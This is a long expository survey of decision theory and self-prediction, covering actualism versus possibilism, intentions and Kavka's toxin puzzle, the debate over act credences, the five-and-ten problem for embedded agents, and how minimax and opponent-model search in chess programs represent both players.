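The best argument for actualism is what happens if he takes the possibilists' advice. He accepts, doesn't write the review, and brings about the worst of the three outcomes. A friend who knew him well would tell him to say no. (Possibilists aren't naive planners. They can agree that he won't write the review, but they think that this has no bearing on what he ought to do.)

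Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape obligations by being lazy or selfish. White quotes David Enoch's version of the objection, that "but I'm not gonna" is no answer when someone tells you to save a drowning child. White replies that the timing of the unwillingness matters. Being unwilling to save the child now is itself the wrong choice, so it can't excuse you. Procrastinate's unwillingness comes later, and a decision today may not remove it, as with the Mother's Day call.

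Actualism also has an awkward result. Actualists can agree that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, since that is the best course open to him, but they also hold that he ought not to accept, which is the first part of that course. Jackson and Pargetter accept this result, while possibilists count it against actualism. White lists a 1976 paper by the philosopher Holly Goldman as a defence of actualism and a 1978 paper of hers as a defence of possibilism.

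Procrastinate usually isn't certain what he will do. In that case he can weigh the odds, as in the Mother's Day example, and accept only if he is likely enough to write the review.

### White's limit on self-prediction

White thinks a prediction can justify sending an email on Mother's Day but not eating the dieter's pizza, and he proposes a rule for telling such cases apart. He develops it with the example of Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let this one out eventually, so he tells it today, when it will get a laugh and make him more popular. If he really is going to betray his friend anyway, the expected-value calculation may well favor telling it today, but White thinks Pierre is using his own disloyalty as an excuse.

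White's rule compares three courses of action:

- the best one, such as keeping the secret for good;
- the second best, such as telling it now, when Pierre gains something;
- the worst, such as trying to keep it and then letting it out for nothing.

People may choose the second best because they expect to end up with the worst, but only for certain reasons. A reason for preferring the second best to the worst doesn't count if it is also a reason for preferring the second best to the *best*. Pierre's laugh doesn't count, because it is also a reason not to keep the secret at all, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it. But if he told the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out at a time when doing so would ruin his friend's reputation, he might be justified, since protecting that reputation is also a reason to keep the secret.

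Procrastinate passes this test if he declines so that the editor gets a review, since that is also a reason to write one. But if accepting would also mean filling in tedious forms, he cannot count that as a reason to decline, because it would be a reason to decline even if he were sure to write the review.

The sophisticated film-goer does worse. The only reason to see the mediocre film is the pleasure of going today, which is also a reason not to wait for the best film, so White's rule excludes it. The rule allows the sophisticated report-writer's prediction on the second Saturday, which just gives them another reason to do what is best for them anyway. In these two examples, at least, the rule excludes only the harmful self-prediction.

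White is less sure about a third case. Patty is trying to give up smoking and has a nearly full packet of cigarettes. She will probably start again, and keeping the packet would then save her about $10. This passes White's test, because being careful with money doesn't conflict with giving up. But keeping the cigarettes also makes her more likely to fail. White suggests that people should perhaps ignore or discount the costs of failure when they consider steps that would help them succeed, such as throwing the packet away. He admits that expected value might also favour throwing it away, since even a small increase in her chance of giving up could be worth more than $10.

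### Intentions as commitments

Planners can predict their later choices from what they have already decided, as well as from their preferences or their record. Michael Bratman draws attention to this in his 1987 book on intention, where he treats an intention as a commitment that shapes further planning. If you decide to run a marathon in six months, you stop weighing whether to do it and start working out how. You turn down a wedding invitation for the same day. You assume you will be in town that weekend, and your friends can plan to come and cheer.

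For this to work, intentions have to be fairly stable. Someone who reconsidered every decision each morning couldn't make plans that depended on earlier ones. Bratman thinks people can change their minds, but they need some reason to reconsider. An intention also has to fit with what a person believes. It would normally be irrational to intend to run the marathon while believing that you probably won't.

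This makes intentions useful to other people and to the planner for the same reason. Both need to know where the runner will be in six months, and the intention lets them predict this without working out from scratch what the runner will prefer then. A friend who has to buy a plane ticket will still want to know how many marathons the runner has signed up for and skipped, because that affects how far the friend can rely on the intention.

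Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, think that the runner shouldn't look at the matter as the friend does. They imagine a marathon that allocates places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one and nothing outside your control interferes, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but only running is up to you. If you decide to run and accept the bookmaker's odds, you are committed to thinking "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't", which they consider incoherent.

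Their alternative is to treat the odds as information about how difficult the project is. If you decide it is worth the effort, you join a training group and watch *Chariots of Fire* in the week before the race, in case you feel like dropping out. They also distinguish two ways you might end up not running. You can decide to run unless you injure your ankle, because an injured ankle is a reason not to run, but deciding to run unless you feel like sleeping in would hardly be a decision.

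This is good advice about how to decide, but planning still involves self-prediction. You watch the film because you predict that you may later want to skip the race. To choose between training alone, joining a group, and paying for a personal trainer as well, you need some idea of how much each would improve your chances of running. Marušić and Schwenkler grant that a 20% risk of failure can prevent you from knowing that you will run, even if your decision was good.

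### The toxin puzzle

If intentions are useful, people might want to form them whenever doing so would benefit them. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle is about whether they can. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner finds the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can then change your mind and not drink the toxin. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis, or a bet that would cost you a fortune if you didn't drink.

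Tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million dollars or not, and drinking won't change that. It will only make you ill. So you will have no reason to drink, and you can see this tonight. If you know that you won't drink, you can't sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, just as they can't believe whatever they are paid to believe. What they can intend depends on their reasons for acting, and the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not to drink.

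Your preferences don't change overnight. Both tonight and tomorrow, you would most like to have the money without the illness. So the puzzle isn't a case of dynamic inconsistency in Strotz's sense, though accurate self-prediction again leaves you worse off. If you naively believed that you would drink, you might collect the million and then find that you had no reason to drink.

A resolute planner would also form the intention, get the money, drink the toxin and be ill for a day, which is a good bargain. McClennen's case for resolute choice relies on comparisons like this one, and David Gauthier has defended a similar view. They argue that a way of choosing is hard to call irrational if it makes people better off by their own standards. Critics reply that this shows only that people benefit from being the kind of person who drinks. When the afternoon comes, the money is already in the bank,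 and the resolute planner still has to explain what they gain by being ill.

Bratman answers the puzzle in a later essay by asking how people would feel about their choice once the plan was over. The film-goer will be glad if they wait for the fourth Saturday and will regret it if they give in on the third. That gives them a reason to stick to their plan even while the third film is more tempting. Someone who drinks the toxin will spend the next day wishing they hadn't, so they have no such reason to stick to the plan. They can work this out before midnight, so they still can't form the intention to drink it.

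## Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

The last two sections covered predictions about later choices, which differ from predictions about a choice someone is making right now. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) shows the difference with breakfast at a guest house. The owner asks whether you will have toast this morning and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. Your answer about tomorrow is a forecast, but if you say yes to toast today, you have ordered it, and she can charge you even if you don't eat it. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether you will have toast today and whether you *expect* to order toast today. It is hard to answer the second question without deciding whether to order the toast.

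The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think you don't need to say what you expect. In Levi's slogan, deliberation crowds out prediction. The probability that an agent gives to an action it is now deciding about is called an act credence, and Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two theses about it:

- No certainty: people choosing between options don't give any of them a probability of 0 or 1.
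- No credence: people choosing between options don't give them any probabilities at all.

Many philosophers accept the no-certainty thesis. Spohn and Levi are the main defenders of the no-credence thesis. If they are right, the "embedded" agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which assign probabilities to all their own actions, shouldn't assign any to the one they are currently choosing.

### Betting on your own breakfast

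Spohn and Levi start from an old way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $20 if it rains, and you would be equally happy to buy or sell it for $9. Your probability of rain is then 9/20, or 45%. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that this doesn't work for your own actions:

1. To have a probability for an event is to have a fair ratio of price to payout for bets on it.
2. Whether you take a bet on your own action depends on how much you would gain, not on that ratio.
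3. So bets on your own action have no fair ratio.
4. So you have no probability for it.

Suppose you would rather not eat toast, but you would eat it for a gain of more than $4. Someone offers you a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if you eat toast. You would gain $5, so you buy it and eat the toast. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 would gain you only $2, so you refuse it. Both tickets cost two thirds of what they pay, so if they were about rain instead, you would buy both or neither.

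In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) compare this way of measuring belief to a bank of switches. Each switch is a bet that a person can accept or decline, and the pattern of settings can reveal what they believe about anything except the settings themselves.

Rabinowicz points out that buying the ticket isn't the same as deciding to eat the toast. If you might not eat it, you could lose your $10. Spohn's argument therefore assumes that you are certain you will act rationally. If you can also work out which act is rational, you can be certain what you will do, which conflicts with the no-certainty thesis.

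The argument doesn't require you to be certain that you would eat the toast after buying the ticket. If you think you probably would, the offer itself makes toast more likely, so your response can't show how likely you thought it was before. But a ticket for tomorrow's toast would also give you a reason to eat toast tomorrow, so the same reasoning would imply that people have no probabilities for their later choices, which planners need. One way to avoid this is to imagine a ticket that you forget as soon as you have bought it, which couldn't affect tomorrow's choice. This doesn't work for today's breakfast if you choose it at the same moment as the ticket, because you have no time to forget.

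Rabinowicz accepts that people have no fair betting ratio for a choice they are making, but he blames the method of measuring belief. Offering a bet can change the belief being measured, so the lack of a fair ratio doesn't show that the person had no such belief. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also thinks that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

Rabinowicz describes a deal that could measure an act credence without changing it. You agree to trade a ticket on your own action at a set price, with no idea whether you will have to buy or sell, so the deal gives you no reason to favour either breakfast. Suppose your probability of eating toast is 70% and the ticket pays $10 if you do. At $6, you would expect to gain $1 by buying or lose $1 by selling. If you judge uncertain deals by their worst case, you will agree only at $7, which reveals the 70%. He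 admits that people are rarely so completely uncertain about which side they will take, and that under Levi's own rule for such choices they would reject the deal.

### Options that are certain not to happen

Levi uses betting differently. Suppose you prefer skipping the toast, and someone offers you a bet that you will skip it.

1. If you are certain that you won't do something, it isn't one of your options.
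2. You lose nothing by skipping the toast and betting that you will, even if the ticket costs as much as it pays.
3. So your fair ratio for skipping is 1, and if fair ratios are probabilities, you are certain to skip.
4. So eating toast isn't one of your options.

The same reasoning works for any inferior option, so a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi thinks people should avoid this result by not giving probabilities to their options.

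Rabinowicz replies that people can want a combination without wanting each part of it. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. In the same way, you may not want to pay full price for the ticket if you are unsure about breakfast. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that he has ruled out such doubts by assuming that you can choose "bet and skip" as a whole and that choosing it is enough to make both happen. Someone who considers the bet on its own, unsure what they will have for breakfast, isn't deliberating about breakfast.

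Levi seems to be right about the case he describes. But he says his argument depends on treating probabilities as betting ratios, which Rabinowicz rejects. Levi also grants that people could have act credences without being incoherent, as long as they didn't use them to calculate expected values. He calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon", so the disagreement is about whether they have a use.

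### What act credences could be for

Spohn has a simpler argument that they have none. To evaluate an action a, a planner weights each possible outcome s by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

Here u(s) is how good the outcome is. The probability of the action itself, P(a), doesn't appear. In the three-move game from the first section, Ruth needs to know how likely Ben is to pass *if* she continues, but not how likely she is to continue. So how likely an agent thinks it is to choose an option makes no difference to which option is best.

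Giving them up means giving up other probabilities too, however. Ben gets a turn only if Ruth continues, so the probability that he gets one is the same as the probability that she continues. More generally, for any event e that is more likely after one choice than another,

P(a) = [P(e) − P(e | not a)] / [P(e | a) − P(e | not a)]

Anyone who has the probabilities on the right can work out P(a).

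Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that such gaps cause problems throughout probability theory. In an example that Liu and Price quote from him, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. On the no-credence thesis, he can't assign a probability to her worrying. Hájek also objects that the thesis makes earlier credences disappear. Suppose you think in the afternoon that you are 50% likely to choose red wine with dinner. When you start to choose, you must lose this credence, although you have learned nothing that counts against it.

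Liu and Price reply that people often have gaps in their beliefs while they are revising them. Their example is Miss Marple, who is 75% confident that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. She spends the afternoon thinking it over in the garden. During that time, it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, but she doesn't have a new figure yet. This shows that a gap can be harmless. Unlike Miss Marple, though, the diner may have no new evidence to think about.

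Rabinowicz also suggests two uses for act credences. They can save time, since a person needn't think hard about an unattractive option they are unlikely to choose. They can also explain why some decisions go back and forth. In a well-known example, Death is waiting for you in one of two towns and is good at predicting which one you will choose. As you lean towards one town, Death becomes more likely to be there, so you lean towards the other, and the same thing happens again.

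Spohn replied to Rabinowicz that decision theory isn't meant to describe the process of deliberation. This fairly defends Spohn's claim about which option is best. But a planner with limited time also has to decide what to think about first, and a rough guess about its own choice could help with that.

### Freedom and bad odds

Other philosophers base the thesis on freedom. When you deliberate, you treat the choice as up to you, but when you predict it, you treat it as something to find out from evidence, like the weather. They argue that predicting your choice while you make it therefore amounts to denying that you are free to make it.

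Hájek objects that a bookmaker who offers odds on your choice doesn't deny your freedom, so you needn't deny it by accepting those odds. Joyce goes further and argues that free choice requires beliefs about one's own decisions. To see yourself as free to do something, you have to believe that deciding to do it will cause you to do it, and you can't reach a decision without forming beliefs about what you are deciding.

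Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek makes the problem look too easy by discussing choices such as which wine to order. She prefers Marušić's example of a would-be marathon runner, and supposes that the runner has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The runner seems to have three choices: believe, against the evidence, that she will run; resolve to run without meaning it; or give up on difficult things. Vavova sees the same problem for a woman starting out in philosophy who knows how many women leave the field.

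Her solution is that deliberation complicates prediction without crowding it out. People need to know their odds, since smokers who ignore how hard it is to quit, for example, may try to do it without support or during a stressful time. But, as Marušić and Schwenkler also argue, a runner shouldn't view a 30% chance of keeping up her training like a 30% chance in a lottery. If she does, she treats something that is up to her as if it weren't, and may cause herself to fail.

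Vavova offers two tentative ideas about how the runner should view the 30%. One is that she can be more than 30% confident, because the statistics don't constrain a free choice the way they constrain a lottery. This is hard to justify, because her earlier resolutions were also up to her and she broke most of them. The other idea is that 30% is a less reliable estimate for the training than for the lottery. That may well be true if she has made only a few resolutions or is now training differently, but then a bookmaker should be less sure too.

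Most of the runner's risk also comes from later choices, such as whether to get up and train on a cold morning. Levi doesn't object to predicting those. The marathon example therefore shows that people need self-predictions when they make difficult plans, but it provides little evidence about act credences.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think the two sides often mean different things by "credence" and "agent". Suppose your phone has studied your habits and gives a 70% chance that you will order toast. If you and your phone count as one agent, that agent has a credence about its own choice while you are still deciding, but if you alone are the agent, it has no such credence.

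They still think that the thesis is correct about people in an important sense, and they explain why using an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your mind for evidence of a belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look "through" the question about your belief to a question about the weather. Similarly, you answer "Will I have toast?" by considering whether toast would be a good idea. You then know what you will do because you have decided, not because you have studied your past breakfasts. Transparency applies only to your own present thoughts and choices, so for yesterday's beliefs or tomorrow's breakfast you need evidence, as anyone else would.

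This also brings Levi closer to Joyce. Liu and Price point out that Joyce treats forming an intention as forming a belief about what you will do, while Levi would put intentions and beliefs in separate categories. But Joyce agrees with Levi that someone who is deliberating can ignore earlier evidence about what they are likely to choose, and that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning.

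For some agents, the ability to predict a choice while making it depends on how they work. Liu and Price imagine two machines that make random choices. One tosses a coin inside itself and can estimate the odds while the coin is in the air. The other has to unplug its processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is back in place. Liu and Price think that transparency gives people a deeper reason for being unable to predict a choice while making it, because people take responsibility for their choices. But they admit that this reason depends on a particular idea of what an agent is.

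### The present choice and later ones

Even if the no-credence thesis is true, planners can predict their later choices. Levi says people can treat these choices the same way as other people's. In 1978 Spohn considered a broader thesis that also covered future actions, but by 1999 he had limited it to present ones.

Rabinowicz uses a game much like Ruth and Ben's to show why the broader thesis would be a problem. Ruth can end the game with 9 for each player, or continue. If she continues, Ben can end it with nothing for either of them, or pass it back to her. On the last move, Ruth chooses between nothing for both and 10 for both. She should continue at the start only if she expects to choose the 10 at the end. If Ben is sure to pass and her chance of choosing the 10 is p, continuing is worth 10p to her, which is more than 9 only if p is above 0.9.

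Now suppose Ruth plans the whole game at once and settles on "continue, then choose 10". Her last move is part of what she is deciding now, so on the no-credence thesis she shouldn't give it a probability. Her plan is worth 10, so she should continue. But if she treats the last move as a later choice and thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it right, continuing is worth only 8, so she should stop. The moves and payoffs are the same in both cases. Levi accepts this result and concludes that choosing a complete strategy and choosing one move at a time are different problems, although decision theorists often treat them as equivalent.

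Levi also counts something as an option for Ruth only if she is certain that she will do it if she chooses it, and this condition determines which problem she faces. If a machine will carry out her plan, she can choose the whole plan now. If she has to make the last move herself and might forget or change her mind, she can choose only the first move now. Her decision about the last move is then just an intention, and she has to take into account how reliably she keeps such intentions.

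A single deliberation can therefore include both choosing and predicting. When Ruth works backwards, she needs probabilities only for the moves that come after the one she is considering.

This stops working if an agent can't tell its choices apart. Rabinowicz mentions the absent-minded driver, a problem from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The driver can't remember whether he has already passed a junction exactly like the one in front of him. To work out where a turn would take him, he may need to estimate what he does at such junctions. But he knows he decides the same way at all of them, so his estimate also applies to the choice he is making now.

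### Beliefs that make themselves true

An agent's beliefs about its own actions can influence those actions. Suppose an agent gives an action credence c, and that having this credence makes the action's actual chance f(c). The credence is accurate if f(c) = c.

Suppose you eat the toast at breakfast if you are sure you will, and leave it if you are sure you won't. Then f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so either belief would be accurate. The philosopher David Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. You can believe whichever you like, because once you hold either belief, that is evidence that it is true.

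Joyce uses this idea to explain how people reach decisions. As Liu and Price describe his account, your confidence that you will decide on toast rises and falls with how attractive toast seems compared with your other options, and once you are certain, you have decided. Because your confidence affects what you do, becoming more confident gives you evidence that the increase was justified. If it had no such effect, becoming more confident because toast seemed attractive would be wishful thinking.

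A belief can make itself true even when there was evidence against it beforehand. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each face stating that the coin landed with that face up. The sentence on top after the toss is always true, but people can still estimate the odds before it. Likewise, someone who has eaten toast every day for a year has good evidence about what they will eat today, and epistemic freedom means only that they don't have to follow that evidence.

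People have much less of this freedom when confidence has only a small effect. Suppose a runner has a 10% chance of finishing her training if she is sure she will fail and a 30% chance if she is sure she will succeed, with f(c) = 0.1 + 0.2c in between. Her only accurate credence is 12.5%. Being sure of success would help her, but she would still be overconfident.

A proposal posted on LessWrong in 2026 defines actions as a kind of self-fulfilling belief. It describes an agent as a predictor connected to something that can affect the world, such as a body. The agent's actions are beliefs that become more likely to be true when the agent believes them, such as "I will pick up that glass of water" but not "the sun will rise". On its own, this definition would also include "I will be hydrated", which is a consequence of drinking and not an action. To exclude such consequences, the proposal counts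 only a smallest set of these beliefs through which all the agent's other effects on the world pass.

It is unclear whether this definition is enough. Believing "I will lie awake tonight" can also make it more likely to come true, but people don't usually lie awake on purpose. The definition also doesn't explain why an agent adopts one self-fulfilling belief instead of another. In Joyce's account, the agent's preferences explain this. The proposal is meant to work without preferences and suggests that built-in biases towards some beliefs might play a similar role, but it doesn't yet include a full mathematical model of this.

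### Predictions that make themselves false

Beliefs about actions can also be self-defeating. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* imagines a rebel called Bob who, when told how likely he is to do something, does it if the figure is below 50% and doesn't otherwise. A machine can predict Bob's behaviour with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the prediction, but no prediction it shows him can be right. A prediction of 70% makes the actual chance 0%, and a prediction of 30% makes it 100%, so no predicted chance c equals f(c), the actual chance once Bob has seen the prediction.

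*Does deliberation limit prediction?* sets this out as three assumptions that can't all be true:

- Some process accurately predicts what any process will do.
- Some process always does something other than what a prediction says it will do.
- The rebellious process can run using the predictor's output.

The halting problem in computer science has a similar structure. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because someone could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of the result.

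A few lines of code could do the same, so Bob doesn't need any special kind of free will. The machine could still predict his choice if it put the prediction in a sealed envelope. He does have to follow a fixed rule, because if he tossed a coin whenever the prediction was exactly 50%, that prediction would be correct.

If Bob tries to predict his own choice and then do the opposite, he must fail at one or the other. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* suggests that he might fail to do the opposite, because once he has formed an intention, he may be unable to avoid knowing what he is about to do.

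### The five-and-ten problem

Self-prediction can also mislead an agent that isn't rebellious at all. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It is a program, A, that knows its own code and the code of its environment, U, which pays whatever amount the agent takes. For a limited time, the agent searches for proofs of statements of this form:

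(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This seems like a sensible way to choose. But in formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, simply because it doesn't take the $10. Let S be the statement "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". The argument then goes as follows:

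1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent will find.
2. The agent takes the $5, because S says that $5 pays more.
3. It receives 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this, because it knows its own code.
6. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
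7. So S does have a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds one and takes the $5.

Because the agent's search is limited, the full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The logic is valid and everything the agent proves is true, but S is true only because the agent acted on it. Frank Ramsey, who helped to found decision theory, noticed the underlying issue in 1929. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he says that "If I do p, q will result" can be read as "Either not-p or q". He adds that people don't need to discover whether p is true, because it is "within our power to make true or false".

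Researchers have suggested several repairs. In one, the agent first looks for a proof that it *won't* take one of the amounts, and immediately takes that amount if it finds one. This makes the agent a rebel like Bob, but only against proofs about itself. As long as its logic proves only true statements, it will never find such a proof, because it would then take the amount and make the proof's conclusion false. The rule also blocks step 2. Even if S has a proof, the agent can't be sure it will take the $5 unless it first rules out finding a proof that it won't take the $10. For an idealised agent that can search through every proof, ruling this out would mean proving that its own logic is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The repair puts the no-certainty thesis into practice, since the agent can't prove which option it will choose while it is still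 choosing.

Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is certain to take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is 0, and the usual formula for the expected payoff conditional on taking it divides by zero. To avoid this, the agent could choose at random once in every hundred decisions. It would then sometimes take the $10 and learn what it pays. This costs little here, but random choices are dangerous when a single bad one could be fatal. A random choice may also have different results from a deliberate one, for example if other people react to the agent's reasons for choosing.

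The agent could also replace its own output in the environment's code, first with 5 and then with 10, and calculate what U returns in each case. This gives the right answer here because the agent's choice appears in only one place. If the environment also contains a copy of the agent, or someone who predicts it, the agent also has to work out whether the copy's choice or the prediction would change along with its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant consider this an open problem.

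## How chess and Go programs represent both players

The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by trying to prove things about a choice it hadn't made yet. Most game-playing programs avoid this by working out what each legal move would lead to and playing the one with the best result, without estimating how likely they are to play each move. They still need to predict the moves after that, both their own and their opponent's, and the classic method is minimax, which Ruth used.

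### Looking a few moves ahead

Ruth could start from the last move because her game had only three moves. In chess, players have about 35 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting each player's separately, according to *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about a chess program that learned by playing against itself. No computer can search a tree that size to the end, so chess programs stop at some depth and score the positions they have reached with an evaluation function. A very simple one adds up the values of each side's pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and takes the difference.

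Depth-limited minimax works like this:

1. List every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on down to the depth limit.
2. Score each position at the limit from the program's point of view.
3. Work back towards the present. If it is the program's turn in a position, give that position the highest score among the positions that could follow it.
4. If it is the opponent's turn, give it the lowest.
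5. Play the move that leads to the highest score.

Step 3 contains the program's self-model and step 4 its other-model. Both assume optimal play, but "optimal" here means only the best move the program can find with its own evaluation function and remaining search. Lai writes that programmers usually model the opponent "to be the same as ourselves". Jeroen Donkers, whose 2003 thesis is about search with opponent models, thinks this is unlikely to be true of any real opponent, except near the end of a game.

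A program's search can also mispredict the program's own later moves. Suppose a program searches three moves deep, and the third move in one line is its queen taking a pawn. The search ends there with the program a pawn ahead, so the line scores +1. But a second pawn defends the first. When the program reaches that turn, it will search three moves deep again and find that the second pawn can take its queen, which makes the capture worth 1 − 9 = −8. It will then play something other than the capture its original plan relied on.

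The program's later self starts its search from a position further on, but its preferences haven't changed as the film-goer's did. A program that searches d moves deep represents its own next turn by a search only d − 2 moves deep, although it will search the full d moves when it gets there. This can also make the program underestimate how well it will play, since the deeper search may find a good move that the shallower one missed.

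Lai calls the pawn example a case of the horizon effect. Searching deeper doesn't remove it, because every search has to stop somewhere. Programs usually address it by searching captures and other forcing moves past the depth limit until the position is quiet. That makes the final scores more reliable, but the program's later self in the search tree still looks less far ahead than the real program will when it chooses that move.

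### What an opponent's mistake is worth

Minimax can also be wrong about the opponent. Suppose a program has two moves, each with two possible replies. The numbers are the program's final scores.

| Program's move | After the opponent's best reply | After the other reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 9 |

Minimax values A at 4 and B at 2, so the program plays A. Now suppose the opponent would answer A correctly but makes a mistake after B with probability q. B is then worth

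2(1 − q) + 9q = 2 + 7q

This is more than 4 if q is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the opponent is just as likely to make a mistake after A, then A is worth 4 + q, and B is better only if q is above 1/3.

Most chess programs would still play A, because it guarantees at least 4, while B guarantees only 2. Lai explains that counting on mistakes is risky, partly because an apparent mistake may be a good move that the program hasn't understood. If a program plays B because it estimates q, the chance that the opponent makes a mistake, at 40%, and q is really 10%, it will average 2.7.

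Andrew Reibman and Bruce Ballard proposed a way to estimate such probabilities in 1983. Their program ranks the opponent's replies from best to worst and makes each one less likely than the one before it:

P(reply ranked i) ∝ (1 − s)^(i − 1)

An opponent with s = 1 always finds the best reply, and one with s close to 0 plays almost at random. If the opponent has only two replies, the chance of a mistake is (1 − s)/(2 − s), so B is better in the example whenever s is below ½.

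Donkers has two objections to this formula. It ignores how hard a position is, so the opponent is as likely to miss an obvious recapture as a deep combination. It also gives the opponent a strangely good self-model, because the program ranks his replies by values that already allow for his later mistakes, as if he knew exactly what they would be. An opponent who knew this and could rank his moves accordingly would have no reason to choose any move but the top-ranked one.

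### Searching with a model of the opponent

Another approach is to predict a particular opponent's mistakes. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search*, describe M*, a generalisation of minimax that simulates the opponent's search. They had published the basic idea in 1993, the same year as a group in Maastricht, who called it opponent-model search.

In its basic form, the program has two evaluation functions, its own and the opponent's, and uses them to calculate two values for each position. The opponent's value, v_op, comes from ordinary minimax with the opponent's evaluation function. The program's value, v, comes from three rules:

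- On the program's turn, v is the highest v among the positions that could follow.
- On the opponent's turn, v is the v of the position with the lowest v_op.
- At the depth limit, v is the program's own evaluation.

Only the second rule differs from minimax. The program predicts the opponent's reply using the opponent's standards, then evaluates the result by its own.

Suppose the opponent in the A/B example cares only about winning pieces. After B, one reply wins a pawn but exposes his king. The program scores the resulting position at 9 for itself. The opponent scores it at only 1 for the program, compared with 3 after the correct reply. He wants the program's score to be as low as possible, so he takes the pawn. Opponent-model search therefore values B at 9 and plays it.

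Hiroyuki Iida and his colleagues in Maastricht also defined the possible gain and the risk of such a move. The gain is how much the move improves on minimax if the opponent model is right, here 9 − 4 = 5. The risk is how much it loses compared with minimax if the opponent instead uses the program's own evaluation and replies correctly, here 4 − 2 = 2. The threshold for q is the risk divided by the sum of the risk and the gain, 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7.

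The opponent's simulated search also includes the program's later moves, and it chooses them using the *opponent's* evaluation function. So the program has two models of itself, one of how it will play and one of how the opponent expects it to play. Carmel and Markovitch's method allows further layers, in which the opponent has a different model of the program, and that model may include a model of the opponent.

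### Why most programs still assume perfect play

These methods worked best when the researchers gave the program a correct model. Donkers reports that in Carmel and Markovitch's checkers experiments, M* outperformed minimax when it knew the opponent's strategy, and its advantage was larger when the opponent searched less deeply or had a worse evaluation function. An incorrect model could make play worse. In another group's Othello experiments, a program that knew its opponent's exact evaluation function gained at most 4 per cent over minimax, and Donkers notes that the group gave no evidence that the gain was statistically significant.

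Programs rarely know their opponents that well. Donkers and van den Herik (2004) tested these methods on several games, including chess, and concluded in *Opponent Models in Games* that they can succeed only "under severe prerequisites". They also describe a risk that remains even if the opponent model is perfect. Suppose the position the program values at 9 is really worth only 1 to it. The opponent sees this and will go there. Opponent-model search correctly predicts that reply, so it values B at 9 and plays it. Minimax wrongly predicts that the opponent will avoid the position, so it values B at 2 and safely plays A.

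This limits what the accuracy claim can promise. Replacing a wrong assumption about the opponent with a correct one made the program's choice worse, because the wrong assumption had been protecting it from an error in its own evaluation. Minimax lets the opponent choose whatever the program likes least, so it never relies on him to choose a position that the program has overrated. (It can still overrate positions that the program plans to move to itself.)

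Modelling the opponent also takes time that a program could spend looking further ahead. Most chess programs save time with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. At best, Lai says, this lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time. Once the program has calculated that A is worth 4 and that one reply to B holds it to 2, it doesn't need to examine the other reply, since B can't be worth more than 2. But the skipped reply is the one worth 9, and a program designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes has to examine it. Carmel and Markovitch found that pruning is impossible for opponent models in general, but they proved that it is safe under a certain condition.

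Searching deeper may well help more than modelling the opponent. In a 1970 experiment on the board game kalah, a program that gave a bonus to positions with several good moves beat ordinary minimax by an average of 0.21 stones, while searching one move deeper than the opponent gained 1.61 stones. The bonus program searched only two moves deep and had no explicit opponent model, so its result is only a rough guide to what modelling could achieve.

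Speculation makes more sense when a player has nothing to lose. Donkers illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player can always win by taking one match and then, after any reply, taking all the rest. But suppose the second player knows that the first player never takes three. After she takes one, he takes one too, leaving three. She will then take one or two, and he can take the rest. Minimax treats all of his replies as equally bad, so he risks nothing by choosing the one that exploits her habit.

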